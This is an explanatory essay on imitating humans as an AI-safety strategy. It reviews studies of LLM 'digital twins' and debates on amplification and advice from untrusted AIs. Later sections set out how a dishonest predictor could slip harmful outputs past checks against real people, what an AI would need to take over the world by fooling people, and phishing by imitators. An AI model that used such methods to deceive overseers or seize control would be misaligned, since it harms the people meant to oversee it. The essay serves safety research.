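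The simulated official could be placed in either of two settings that both seem fair. In the first, she spends a month alone with the reports and accounts. She finds that the meadow would save the town £4 million compared with the embankment, and that the farm is worth £1 million. The council could pay the farmer twice that and still be £2 million better off, so she recommends the meadow.

In the other setting, she spends the month holding hearings in the town hall. The farmer tells her that his family has worked the land for a century and that he would refuse any sum. His neighbours say that if the council can flood his land, it can flood theirs. After the hearings, she recommends the embankment.

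Nobody deceived her in either month. The engineers could add transcripts of the hearings to her files in the quiet room, but reading a refusal is different from hearing it from the man who would lose his farm. Meeting him may have helped her understand the loss, or it may have made her give too much weight to him and too little to the taxpayers who stayed at home. The town could ask her which month she trusts more, but somebody would have to choose a setting for that question too, and she might defend whichever month she had just been through.

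A critic of Dai's proposal made a similar point about real people, saying he would often trust those who are in a situation over idealised people who think about it from somewhere safe. Someone replied that idealised people can choose to have any experience they think would improve their judgment. The critic mostly accepted this but pointed out that idealised people might refuse a painful experience, such as torture, even if they needed it to decide what real people should do.

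The town does learn that the official rejects the gates in both months, which is useful. It could question her in several reasonable settings and act without further consultation only where her answers agree. Where they differ, her values, as far as anyone can tell, don't settle the question.

### Whether the simulated person has interests

Dai's puzzle about the game applies to the simulated official. If experience depends on how a mind works rather than what it is made of, a simulation detailed enough to reflect as she does may well have experiences of its own. Anyone who thinks experience requires a living body would disagree, and no test can settle the matter. The case for experience is weaker for an imitator that predicts only "approved" or "refused", since it can do that without reproducing much of her mind.

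Making an imitation more accurate therefore makes it harder to justify ethically. The essay that crazy88 co-authored notes that its parliament might need fairly accurate simulations, which could make its designers responsible for the people they create. Sobel's amnesia procedure would be worse, since it puts someone through life after life and erases her memory each time. The designers could instead use more abstract predictions of the official, which are less likely to have feelings but might leave out whatever would have changed her mind.

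The real official's consent helps only a little. Her simulated self would remember giving it, but would be the one who had to spend the year in the quiet room. The simulated official might be lonely, or might not want to be switched off when the year ended.

Her interests could also distort her answer. If the simulation stops when she recommends a scheme, she has a reason to keep asking for more time. If the engineers promise her a pleasant life afterwards, she has a reason to say what she thinks they want to hear. Removing her concern for herself would avoid this, but she would no longer be an exact imitation of the official.

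### One official and many people

The flood scheme affects the farmer, the taxpayers and the next village, and none of them has agreed to live by the official's values. Her decisions have authority because the council appointed her and can overrule her. An exact imitation would make the same decisions, but that wouldn't give it her authority.

The official could try to imagine being each person affected, then choose what would be best overall. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* finds two flaws in this method. Some people have characteristics that she couldn't acquire without ceasing to be herself, so she can't fully put herself in their place. And she may prefer one life to another for reasons unrelated to how well each goes for the person living it. She might admire the farmer's hard work, for example, and overlook that he is miserable.

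Even if the official imagined everyone's life correctly, she might combine them in the wrong way. A person can reasonably accept a bad year now for better years later, because that same person will enjoy the benefit. If the official treats the valley as though it were one person, she makes the farmer worse off for a benefit that other people receive. Tenenbaum quotes the philosopher John Rawls's version of this complaint, that utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise total well-being, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

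In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed basing an AI's goal on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. As crazy88 and a co-author observe, working this out may require at least partly working out what each individual would want under those conditions, in which case Sobel's objections would apply to each person. In one variant, an AI would first work out what each person would want after reflection, and the idealised people would then negotiate. The engineers would need to imitate the farmer and the villagers downstream as well as the official, although neither the farmer nor any of the villagers has left four hundred decisions on file.

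## How well current language models imitate individual people

The farmer and the villagers have no recorded decisions, but somebody could interview them and give the transcripts to a language model. Researchers have done this with ordinary Americans and compared the model's answers with the people's own. Nearly all the questions came from surveys and short experiments, so the results are much better evidence about everyday opinions than about decisions like the one on the gates.

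Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, imitated 1,052 adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The script covered their life stories, work, health, politics and what they valued most, and the average participant spoke about 6,500 words. To imitate someone, the researchers put the whole transcript into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. They didn't train the model further.

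The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Participants also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five social science experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

### Normalised accuracy

The imitators chose the same survey answer as the person they imitated 68.85 per cent of the time. The participants themselves repeated only 81.25 per cent of their answers two weeks later, so Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second, which gives a *normalised accuracy* of 0.85.

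Suppose the official answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later. Her imitator matches 68 of her first answers, so its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. Dividing by 80 makes the score fairer, because we can't expect an imitator to predict answers she wouldn't give twice.

The imitator's normalised accuracy of 85 per cent is an upper limit on the share of her settled opinions it gets right. Some of its 68 matches may be on the 20 questions where she changed her mind. If it matches her on all 20 of those, it is right on only 48 of the 80 answers she repeated, or 60 per cent.

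A score of 1 doesn't show that an imitation is exact, either. Suppose the official says yes to a certain question with probability 0.8 each time she is asked. If she is asked twice, her answers will match 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of the time. An exact imitation would also match her 68 per cent of the time and score 1. A cruder imitator that always answers yes would match her 80 per cent of the time and score 1.18. Real imitators also tend to be more consistent than people. When Park and colleagues later put the same survey questions twice to imitators running on a newer model, the answers agreed 96 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for people.

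Imitators given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, just 0.14 less than those given the two-hour interview.

### Results with a current model

In 2026, Park and colleagues rebuilt the imitators with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed 27 survey questions from the original test that nearly repeated interview questions, leaving 150. With those 27 included, the interview-based imitators' accuracy would have been about three percentage points higher.

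Some of the new imitators used a participant's other survey and personality answers instead of the interview or along with it. The error in the money games is the average difference between the imitator's choice and the person's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model knew about the person | Same survey answer | Error in money games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
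| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

A more useful summary than normalised accuracy is how far the personal data moved the imitator from the demographic guess towards the person's own consistency. For the survey questions, that is

$$\frac{72.8-60.4}{79.5-60.4}\approx 0.65$$

So the richest data closed about two-thirds of the gap. For the games, they closed none of it.

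Given the personal data, the newer model was about four points more accurate on the survey than GPT-4o. But it improved by almost as much when given only demographics, so the personal data added about as much accuracy as they had for GPT-4o. A comparison of two models is weak evidence about future ones, but it suggests that a model can get better at predicting what Americans think without getting much better at using information about a particular person.

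Longer interviews may not help much. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, the imitators kept 74 per cent of their lead over the demographic version. A standard statistical method that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions did about as well as the best imitators, at 72.6 per cent. But the language model doesn't need other people's answers to the question, which matters for the town because there is no survey about its gates.

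Park and colleagues had the imitators of 200 participants give a probability for each possible answer. These probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers rated 70 per cent likely were right about 70 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for an imitator that consults the official when it is unsure, but nobody has shown that the calibration would hold for a kind of decision the official had never faced.

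Three members of the team have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They collected the data and did the first analysis before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Digital twins

Other researchers call an imitation of a particular person a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) presents a public dataset for building them, drawn from 2,058 Americans who each spent nearly two and a half hours answering about 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that the first twins averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy on questions held back from them, about 88 per cent of the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

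Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The team invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects including privacy, hiring, politics, luxury goods and fairness. They compared 1,784 participants' responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes, having registered the outcomes and the main measures in advance.

Accuracy here means one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the official rates a scheme 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin rates it 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

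| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows is too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation did improve, and Peng and colleagues explain how that can happen. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Twins with the full data might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still misses each answer by one point.

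The twins are poor even at ranking people by their answers. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent using demographic facts alone and 50 per cent by tossing a coin. People's own inconsistency lowers these correlations, but correcting for it would raise them only a little.

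The twins ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 they trained on the dataset. The highest correlation from any setup was 0.232.

These results look much worse than Park's, partly because the two teams calculated correlation differently. For each person, Park's team correlated the imitator's answers with the person's across a set of questions. An imitator can do well on that measure just by giving popular answers. If nearly everyone rates honesty at 7, punctuality at 4 and littering at 1, an imitator that gives 7, 4 and 1 for everybody will produce answers that correlate almost perfectly with each person's, even though they don't distinguish one person from another.

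But the measure doesn't fully explain the difference, because personal data also improved accuracy in Park's study but barely improved it in Peng's. Park's team used a newer model and had interviews. Their questions were also closer to the information the model had, since the survey-based imitators predicted a person's answer to one General Social Survey question from their other answers to the survey. Peng's participants later answered questions on new subjects. Testing Park's richest imitators on Peng's questions would show how much of the difference comes from the questions, but nobody seems to have done this.

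### Less variety than among real people

Peng's twins varied less than the people they imitated on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own, and closer still to those of a model given only demographics. The personal data moved the twins' answers roughly toward the person's, but not far enough.

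Park and colleagues found the same problem in their demographic imitators, which matched a model with no personal information 75 per cent of the time and the actual person only 61 per cent of the time. Imitators given interviews and survey answers matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the model with no personal information 64 per cent. The survey answers these imitators produced had 87 per cent of the spread of real people's, compared with 70 per cent for the demographic imitators. In the money games, the spread was only about 55 per cent of real people's.

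This could badly mislead a town that wanted to hear from everyone affected. If it built imitations of 300 residents and asked them about the meadow, the answers would probably include too few unusual views. The imitation of the farmer who would refuse any sum might instead ask for a bit more money.

Adding random variation to each imitator's answers wouldn't solve this. The answers would be as varied as real ones, but the unusual answers would be attributed to the wrong residents.

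### Moral and political questions

Raw accuracy makes it hard to compare subjects, because some questions are easier to guess. Park and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If the official and her imitator agree on 69 per cent of yes-or-no questions and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, κ is (0.69 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.38.

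| Kind of question | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and other survey answers | Person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Facts and behaviour | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The interview was much more informative about facts than about moral views, probably because people telling their life story mention their jobs and families but seldom go through their moral opinions one by one. Adding other survey answers greatly improved the imitation of attitudes. This suggests collecting the official's judgments on many specific moral questions, as well as her life story and old files, when building an imitator of her.

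The imitators' political answers also followed ideology more closely than real people's did. Across 92 political and social questions, the average strength of the correlation between answers and ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.38 for the imitators with the most data, and 0.57 for the demographic ones. In one case, the model inferred a participant's view of the death penalty from a statement that they were very liberal on almost everything. That is often a good guess, but it will be wrong for anyone who disagrees with their own side on that issue. If the official usually favours low taxes and cheap schemes but would pay almost anything to avoid flooding someone else's village, her imitator could easily miss the exception.

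Peng's twins did worse on political outcomes than on others, and worse where one answer would make a person look good. Their answers also consistently showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and less objection to algorithms in hiring than their humans' answers did. Asking more twins wouldn't cancel out these biases. Park's imitators with the richest data showed almost no overall lean towards liberal or conservative answers, so the biases may depend on the model or the questions.

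### Questions the person's data don't cover

Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 search 200 participants' interviews for the answer to every survey question. It found a direct answer to about 10 per cent of the questions and a reasonable basis for inferring the answer to another 31 per cent. For questions about social and moral attitudes, the combined figure was only 24 per cent.

The imitators were nine points more accurate than the demographic ones over all the questions, and about five points more accurate on the questions that the interview neither answered nor clearly implied. So personal data can help with subjects that the person never discussed, though it helps less. The same model imitated the people and decided which answers were missing from the interview, so it may have overlooked some clues that it used when imitating.

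In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, Park and colleagues built imitators of 100 participants from their survey, personality and game answers, leaving out every answer in the same category as the question being tested. Normalised accuracy on the survey was 0.76, only a little above the 0.71 for imitators built from demographics. In the later analysis, GPT-4o imitators scored 0.82 when only the answer to the question itself was left out. The two analyses differ in other ways, but the comparison also suggests that much of the benefit of survey data comes from closely related questions.

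The money games are the closest the study comes to decisions with consequences, although a participant could win at most $10 in each round of testing. No interview contained a person's choices in the games, and Claude found a basis for inferring them in only about 5 per cent of cases. Even the best-informed imitators were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is involved. This is a serious concern for the town, which would be asking the imitator about decisions in which people lose their land.

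Peng's team found another sign that success on familiar questions can mislead. The default effect is people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known published experiment, but not in a new one, probably because they had picked up the published result from the model's training text.

### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) instead took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the training data included more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts what a participant will do on each trial.

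Centaur also improved predictions for people and experiments that were not in its training data, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*. This is better evidence than success on familiar tasks, because the model had to apply what it had learned to new cases. But a new psychology experiment is still much more similar to other psychology experiments than to a high-stakes decision such as whether to flood a village.

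Critics mostly object to what Binz and colleagues infer from these results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and treat its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it works somewhat as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. It specifies no mechanism for how people think, and it could probably learn to predict any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not they came from humans.

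If the predictions are right, the town doesn't need a theory of the official's mind. But the criticism matters for the gates, where nobody can check the predictions. A model that reaches her usual answers in a different way than she does may no longer agree with her there.

Centaur hasn't yet improved imitations of particular people. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they used it instead of GPT-4.1 to run their digital twins. They suggest that the cause may have been the older Llama model that Centaur is built on, the format of the questions, or the questions being unfamiliar to the model.

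### Why survey answers are weak evidence

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* notes that existing tests mainly measure how well twins predict held-back answers or reproduce known patterns of behaviour. A twin could score highly on such a test through any of several abilities that would be of little use for the gates.

An imitator's correct answers may simply reflect what most people answer. Giving everyone the most common answer matched about 57 per cent of the answers in Park's study. The model may also have learned which opinions tend to go together from decades of published survey research. But no published research describes how views on flooding the next village go with views on taxes or farming.

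A survey answer has no consequences for the person giving it, so she may answer in a few seconds and never think about it again. Before approving the gates, the official would read reports, talk to people and imagine facing the villagers afterwards. Her considered decision might differ from her survey answer, so an imitator that predicts the survey answer perfectly could still get the decision wrong.

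Surveys also count all mistakes equally. Being wrong about the official's favourite kind of music lowers an imitator's score as much as being wrong about whether she would drown somebody. And a survey's questions don't depend on the imitator's answers, whereas planning software would search for cases the imitator gets wrong.

### A test on new, high-stakes questions

A better test would use people who already make consequential decisions, such as 200 planning officials from different towns. It could work like this:

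1. Researchers interview the officials, collect their past decisions and build the imitators. They then freeze the imitators, so that nobody can adjust them to the test.
2. People who haven't seen the imitators write forty new cases for each official. Reviewers check that neither the official's data nor published sources settle the answer. Some cases come in pairs that differ in a single respect, such as whether a cheap scheme floods farmland or wasteland, to show which consideration matters to her.
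3. Each official has several days to decide, with access to reports and colleagues, and records her reasons and how firmly she holds her view. She doesn't see the imitator's answers. A month later she judges reworded versions of some cases, which shows how consistent she is.
4. Some of the decisions have real consequences. For example, a charity could give each official a say over a modest local budget, then pick one of her cases at random and carry out her decision.
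5. The researchers compare each imitator with a demographic imitator, a model that knows nothing about her, and the majority view of the other officials. They also swap the imitators between officials.

Researchers can check whether an imitator has learned anything specific to its own person by swapping in an imitator of someone else. Suppose a town has an imitator of one of its officials. If an imitator of an official in another town predicts her decisions just as well, the town has an imitation of officials in general. Researchers should also report accuracy separately for the cases where she disagrees with most of her colleagues. If she agrees with them on 80 cases out of 100, an imitator that always gives the majority view will score 80 per cent but be wrong in the 20 cases where her own values make a difference.

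Researchers could not make the flooding of a village real, but they could give some officials a real small budget decision and others a hypothetical version of it, then measure how much real stakes change the answers. If the imitators failed to predict that change when a few thousand pounds were at stake, there would be little reason to trust them when much more was.

The most important figure would be how often an imitator approves something that its official firmly refuses both times. A single official can't provide enough cases to measure this precisely. If she firmly refuses 20 schemes and her imitator approves none of them, its true error rate on such schemes could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Pooling 4,000 such refusals from 200 officials could bring the limit below one in a thousand, if the errors were independent. But that limit would apply to the average,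 and a few officials' imitators could be much worse.

In a final round, planning software would search thousands of new schemes for those each imitator rated highest, and the real official would judge the top few. An imitator might agree with her on 90 per cent of the cases that people wrote but only 40 per cent of those the software found. The town would then have some reason to use the imitator to sort ordinary applications, but not to have software search for plans the imitator rates highly.

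## Whether an imitation limited to human ability is useful enough

An imitator that passed such a test would design flood defences about as well as the official it imitates, which may not be good enough. If the river needs a defence that no official in the country could have thought of, a faithful imitation of one of them won't think of it either.

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator is safe because it does only what people would do. For the same reason, it is very unlikely to produce a flood plan far beyond human ability. The town could imitate a better engineer, but it would still be limited by the ability of the best engineer alive.

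### Speed and copies

The simplest way to get more work from an imitation is to run it faster. If the official works 2,000 hours a year, an imitation running a thousand times faster does a year of her work in two hours. The gain is smaller when the work involves waiting. If a tenth of a project's time is spent on soil tests and council meetings, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster.

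Running many copies of the official helps with problems that she would occasionally solve. If she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a good design, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. Somebody must then pick it out from the failures. If she has no chance, a billion copies won't help. The copies also share the gaps in her knowledge. A real planning office employs a hydrologist and a lawyer, but a thousand copies of the official include neither until some of them retrain.

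Copies might eventually share what they learn. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) expects that, within a decade or two, there will be billions of human-like intelligences on a server that can copy and merge their learning. That would be very useful, but no person has ever had the memories of a thousand colleagues, so the official's record could not show what she would do after such a merge.

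The limit is also a little higher than one person's ordinary performance. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that an imitator can beat an inconsistent person by averaging out the inconsistency. If the official's cost estimates vary by £10,000 around the right figure, an imitator that learns her average estimate will usually be closer than she is. If her estimates are always £30,000 too low, the imitator's will be too. Training on a second official with different experience could make the imitator accurate on subjects that only one of them knows.

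This kind of improvement is safer for costs than for values. If the official is torn between the meadow and the embankment, her answers may vary because she has two strong, conflicting concerns. Averaging them could produce a mild preference she never has.

### Whether exact imitation would come too late

In the exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky raises a different worry about ability, which is that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that beats the Japanese Go master Shuusaku is easier to build than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell apart from his. Similarly, a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

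Eli, a forum reader who posted notes on the exchange, explains that this is because imitation is a very exact target. A program can beat Shuusaku with any of a huge number of strong moves, but to imitate him it must reproduce his particular preferences and mistakes. Predicting written work is also difficult because the official may spend three days on a report, while a language model has to predict each word with a small, fixed amount of computation.

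If Yudkowsky is right, AI able to do great harm will be possible before anyone can build an exact imitation. Careful developers would have to wait while others went ahead. They would also need a learner so powerful that it could itself be dangerous. Christiano agrees that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming one.

A rougher imitation should be easier to produce, but Yudkowsky doubts that it would be easy enough. He considers imitating people of below-average intelligence for one day at a time, well enough that the imitations stay sensible and decent inside a strange organisation. He thinks even this would require an AI that could model whole minds of roughly that kind, and that such an AI could probably slip harmful outputs past its makers.

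He also estimates what it might cost to catch a dishonest imitator by comparing it with real people. In his example, an organisation of imitations sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor gives a harmful replacement a one-in-a-million chance in each of a billion places. About a thousand harmful messages would get through. But each comparison with a real person's output lowers the predictor's odds by only about one part in a million:

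$$\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{7{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-7}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}100}$$

It takes seven million comparisons to reach odds of roughly a thousand to one against the predictor. If each comparison takes one person a day, that is about 28,000 working years. Christiano's best guess is that better mathematics could reduce this to a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor, under plausible assumptions. He is more worried about computing overhead, and thinks that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach fail, because less careful projects would get ahead.

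### The cost of modelling people

Cohen faced a similar objection in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, his 2019 post proposing the household of imitated people. A commenter argued that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than a generally capable AI, and needs more specific and expensive training data. Developers might create a capable AI with a crude training method and a lot of computing power, and that AI would then learn about people efficiently by itself. To build a safe imitation, they would have to get the needed accuracy from the crude method itself.

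Cohen replied that developers could use the same crude method to create an efficient general predictor, then give it the household's record. He also did not think predicting a household was harder than understanding the world. A capable AI's model of the world has to include people, and a model of the household has to include what its members know about the world.

The commenter answered that a goal-directed AI can choose how much detail it needs. It can ignore people when playing chess and model them coarsely when driving. The commenter said an imitator has to reproduce the whole person, even a childhood memory that affects one decision for no useful reason. Cohen accepted that reinforcement learning needs far less data for chess. But he said the imitator only has to predict people in the situations they actually meet, whereas a planner must also work out how they would react to plans it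 ends up rejecting. He also thought an imitator could safely miss most odd habits.

His main reply concerned the task that makes AI dangerous. To take over the world, an AI would have to predict how people reason strategically, what makes them suspicious and how to fool them. Let *h* be the amount of experience a learner needs to predict people well, and *d* the extra amount needed to turn that knowledge into control of the world. Cohen's estimate was

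$$\text{useful imitator: about } h,\qquad \text{dangerous planner: } h+d,\qquad d\ll h$$

On these figures, the imitator comes first, but only narrowly. The commenter provisionally accepted that an AI might need a good model of human strategy to take over, but still saw a risk that an AI with a much worse model could find a way to kill everyone. A safe imitator must also model people's values accurately, whereas a dangerous planner needs to predict little more than that people would oppose it.

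If the planner needs only 0.6*h*, a careful team has to gather experience about 1.7 times as fast as its rivals to finish at the same time. Neither side had measured this fraction. Cohen's estimate seems plausible for a takeover by persuasion and fraud, but much less plausible for one that relies on a new weapon.

The two also compared a planner and an imitator at phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password or running a harmful file). The planner models its target directly, while the imitator models a person who is modelling the target, so it inherits that person's misunderstandings. Cohen agreed that the planner would be much better at phishing. He thought human-level phishing by many fast imitations could still be enough for a careful team, if the team had them before anyone else had a planner able to take over.

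### Many imitations working together

Amplification is meant to produce more ability than one person has, without training a system to maximise results. In Christiano's version, the official answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for imitations of herself to answer. Engineers then train a new imitator to predict the whole team's answers, and the official uses copies of it as helpers in the next round.

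The process can multiply work very quickly. If she has five helpers each time, the amount of work behind one answer after *n* rounds is

$$N_n=1+5N_{n-1},\qquad N_0=1$$

If each piece of work takes a day, the imitator from the sixth round stands in for 19,531 days of work, or about 78 working years. But it also has to be accurate, and in each round it has to imitate something more capable than in the last. Christiano's worry about a robot that can't match the person it copies is most serious here, because the imitator will eventually fail to match the team.

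Cohen was concerned that if the real official always works as the manager, the engineers collect no new training data on the smaller jobs, such as making a spreadsheet that a manager can use. He preferred a flexible organisation of imitations that call in a real person on any task where they would learn enough from the answer.

Yudkowsky objects that a team of good people can behave in ways none of them would choose. He adapts John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room may produce good Chinese while the man understands none of it, so he can't make its restaurant orders reflect his own taste. Similarly, thousands of decent people could carry out steps of a calculation without knowing whether its result would help or hurt anyone. Yudkowsky called Christiano's early description of such a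 team a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

Yudkowsky asked how copies of a clever person could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error, if each copy knew only arithmetic, could learn algebra in a day, and stopped existing at the end of that day. No copy would have time to learn calculus. He suspected that they could succeed only by running a program they didn't understand, in which case their good intentions wouldn't affect what the program was for.

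A flood scheme could go wrong in the same way, even though the work is much simpler. One copy of the official checks the soil, another checks the cost, and another checks the height of the water in the town. Each gives the answer she would have given. If no copy is assigned to check where the diverted water goes, the team may recommend the gates without knowing this.

Christiano replies that he thinks systems become misaligned through particular kinds of optimisation. He therefore wants to start with weak agents that don't do any of these, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. He says he never meant to argue that good parts make a good whole, and he concedes that well-meaning agents could carry out harmful optimisation together, which would leave him with the original problem. He sees the disagreement as one about whether people can safely divide difficult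 thinking into small parts, and he hopes to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

The engineers can therefore watch for copies that generate thousands of plans and keep whichever ones other copies approve. Those copies have rebuilt the planning software inside the team, and the plans that survive will tend to be ones the approving copies misjudge. Splitting a question about soil into questions about clay and drainage doesn't select for such mistakes, but this method may not be powerful enough to design something the official couldn't have designed in 78 years.

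Yudkowsky also doubts that repeated amplification will stay accurate by itself. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, improved by searching ahead and training its network to predict what the search found. The rules of Go determined who had won, which provided an outside check. A network that only spent longer evaluating its moves, and then trained on its own evaluations, would have no such check, and neither would a team working out what the official values. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short time.

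*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers how alignment methods might fail when one AI can exploit another's errors. It subjectively rates the risk of plain imitation as low to medium, of amplified imitation as medium, and of methods that train a system against a learned model of human preferences as high. By these ratings, amplification loses some of imitation's safety but keeps a good part of it.

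### Taking advice from a slightly smarter AI

In 2025, the alignment researcher Cole Wyeth, working with Abram Demski, proposed a different way to go beyond one person's ability, called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. A person, the principal, takes advice from a slightly smarter AI, under rules designed to make the advice safe even if the AI is hostile. Engineers then train an imitator on the behaviour of the pair. The imitator becomes the next principal and takes advice from an AI slightly smarter than itself.

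Here the extra ability comes from the adviser, not from many copies of the person. Imitation matters because it moves the result onto a computer. Wyeth thinks this step is probably safe, for the reasons Cohen and Hutter give.

One of his examples shows how a principal might use an adviser they don't trust. The principal can take $6 or enter a lottery with ten equally likely tickets, each worth either $10 or nothing. Only the adviser can calculate what a ticket is worth, but the principal can easily check the answer. If the adviser shows that seven tickets pay, the lottery is worth at least $7, so the principal should enter. If it shows only that five pay, the principal should assume that it may be hiding five losing tickets, which would make the lottery worth only $5.

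Now suppose the other five tickets are too hard even for the adviser. It can't have hidden bad news that it doesn't have, so the principal can treat each as having an even chance of paying. The lottery is then worth

$$0.5\times10+0.5\times0.5\times10=7.5$$

and the principal should enter. The limit on what the adviser can work out is what makes the advice usable, which is why the adviser must be only slightly smarter.

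In the most cautious form of the scheme, the adviser may only prove or disprove statements that the principal has chosen. A program reports whether the proof is valid and nobody reads it, so the adviser's only choice is whether to supply a valid one. This would protect the official from persuasion, but it wouldn't help much with the gates, since no theorem can establish whether a plan for them will harm the next village. Commenters doubted that anyone could prove practical advice harmless without a perfect model of the world. Wyeth hopes to extend the method to weaker kinds of argument that make advice safe on average.

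He said that most of the mathematics remained to be done, and put the chance of catastrophe at around 25 per cent even if people did everything right. He later doubted that the plan would work as it stood. A language model can do an enormous amount of calculation during training and store the results, so it is hard to know what an adviser can't work out. He still thinks the scheme may be a useful simplification for theoretical work.

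### Whether an imitator can learn as people do

The longest dispute about Wyeth's proposal was over learning. Byrnes accepted that imitation might capture a person's abilities at one moment, but he didn't think it could capture how the person masters a new subject over weeks and months. The official knew little about hydrology when she started her job. A copy of what she knows today isn't enough if the town needs its imitator to become an expert on a new kind of barrier.

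Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. Suppose engineers record its progress from beginner to a rating of 2,500, about the level of a grandmaster, and train an ordinary network on the record. Byrnes felt strongly that this network couldn't continue the process up to 3,500 without further changes to its parameters. Going from 2,500 to 3,500 would be a huge improvement, since by the usual rating formula a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent is expected to score about 0.3 per cent against them.

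Branwen replied that a language model could in principle write out board positions with estimates of who was winning, look a few moves ahead, correct the estimates, and train on the corrections. Byrnes didn't particularly disagree, but he argued that some process has to change the model's parameters as it works, and that this process isn't imitation of the person.

That matters because Wyeth relied on the argument that pure imitation is safe. Byrnes gave the example of a Pac-Man player trained on people who were kind to the ghosts. If the player then trains further to raise its score, the kindness will soon disappear. An imitation of the official that kept learning from how much money its schemes saved might lose her concern for the farmer just as quickly.

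Wyeth instead had in mind that a person's way of learning is part of the person, so a good enough imitator should learn that too, and change itself as she would have changed. Engineers would need a system that could represent many ways of learning, and would use the official's record to find the one that matched hers. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if her way of learning was among the candidates. In the discussion of his later post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he said that the ways of learning a language model can represent are far from including the true one, however much text the model can take in at once. This is the realizability problem again, and it is probably worse here, because the official's files show what she decided much more clearly than how she learned.

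Byrnes then asked why engineers would need Wyeth's scheme if they could imitate a person's learning. They could instead run a million copies of a good researcher at a hundred times normal speed and ask them to solve alignment. Wyeth answered that nobody knows what a faithful imitation of a person would do after a thousand years, since no person has lived that long. He thought copies run for shorter times would be powerful but probably less capable than the alternatives, and he wanted a plan that could eventually go well beyond human ability.

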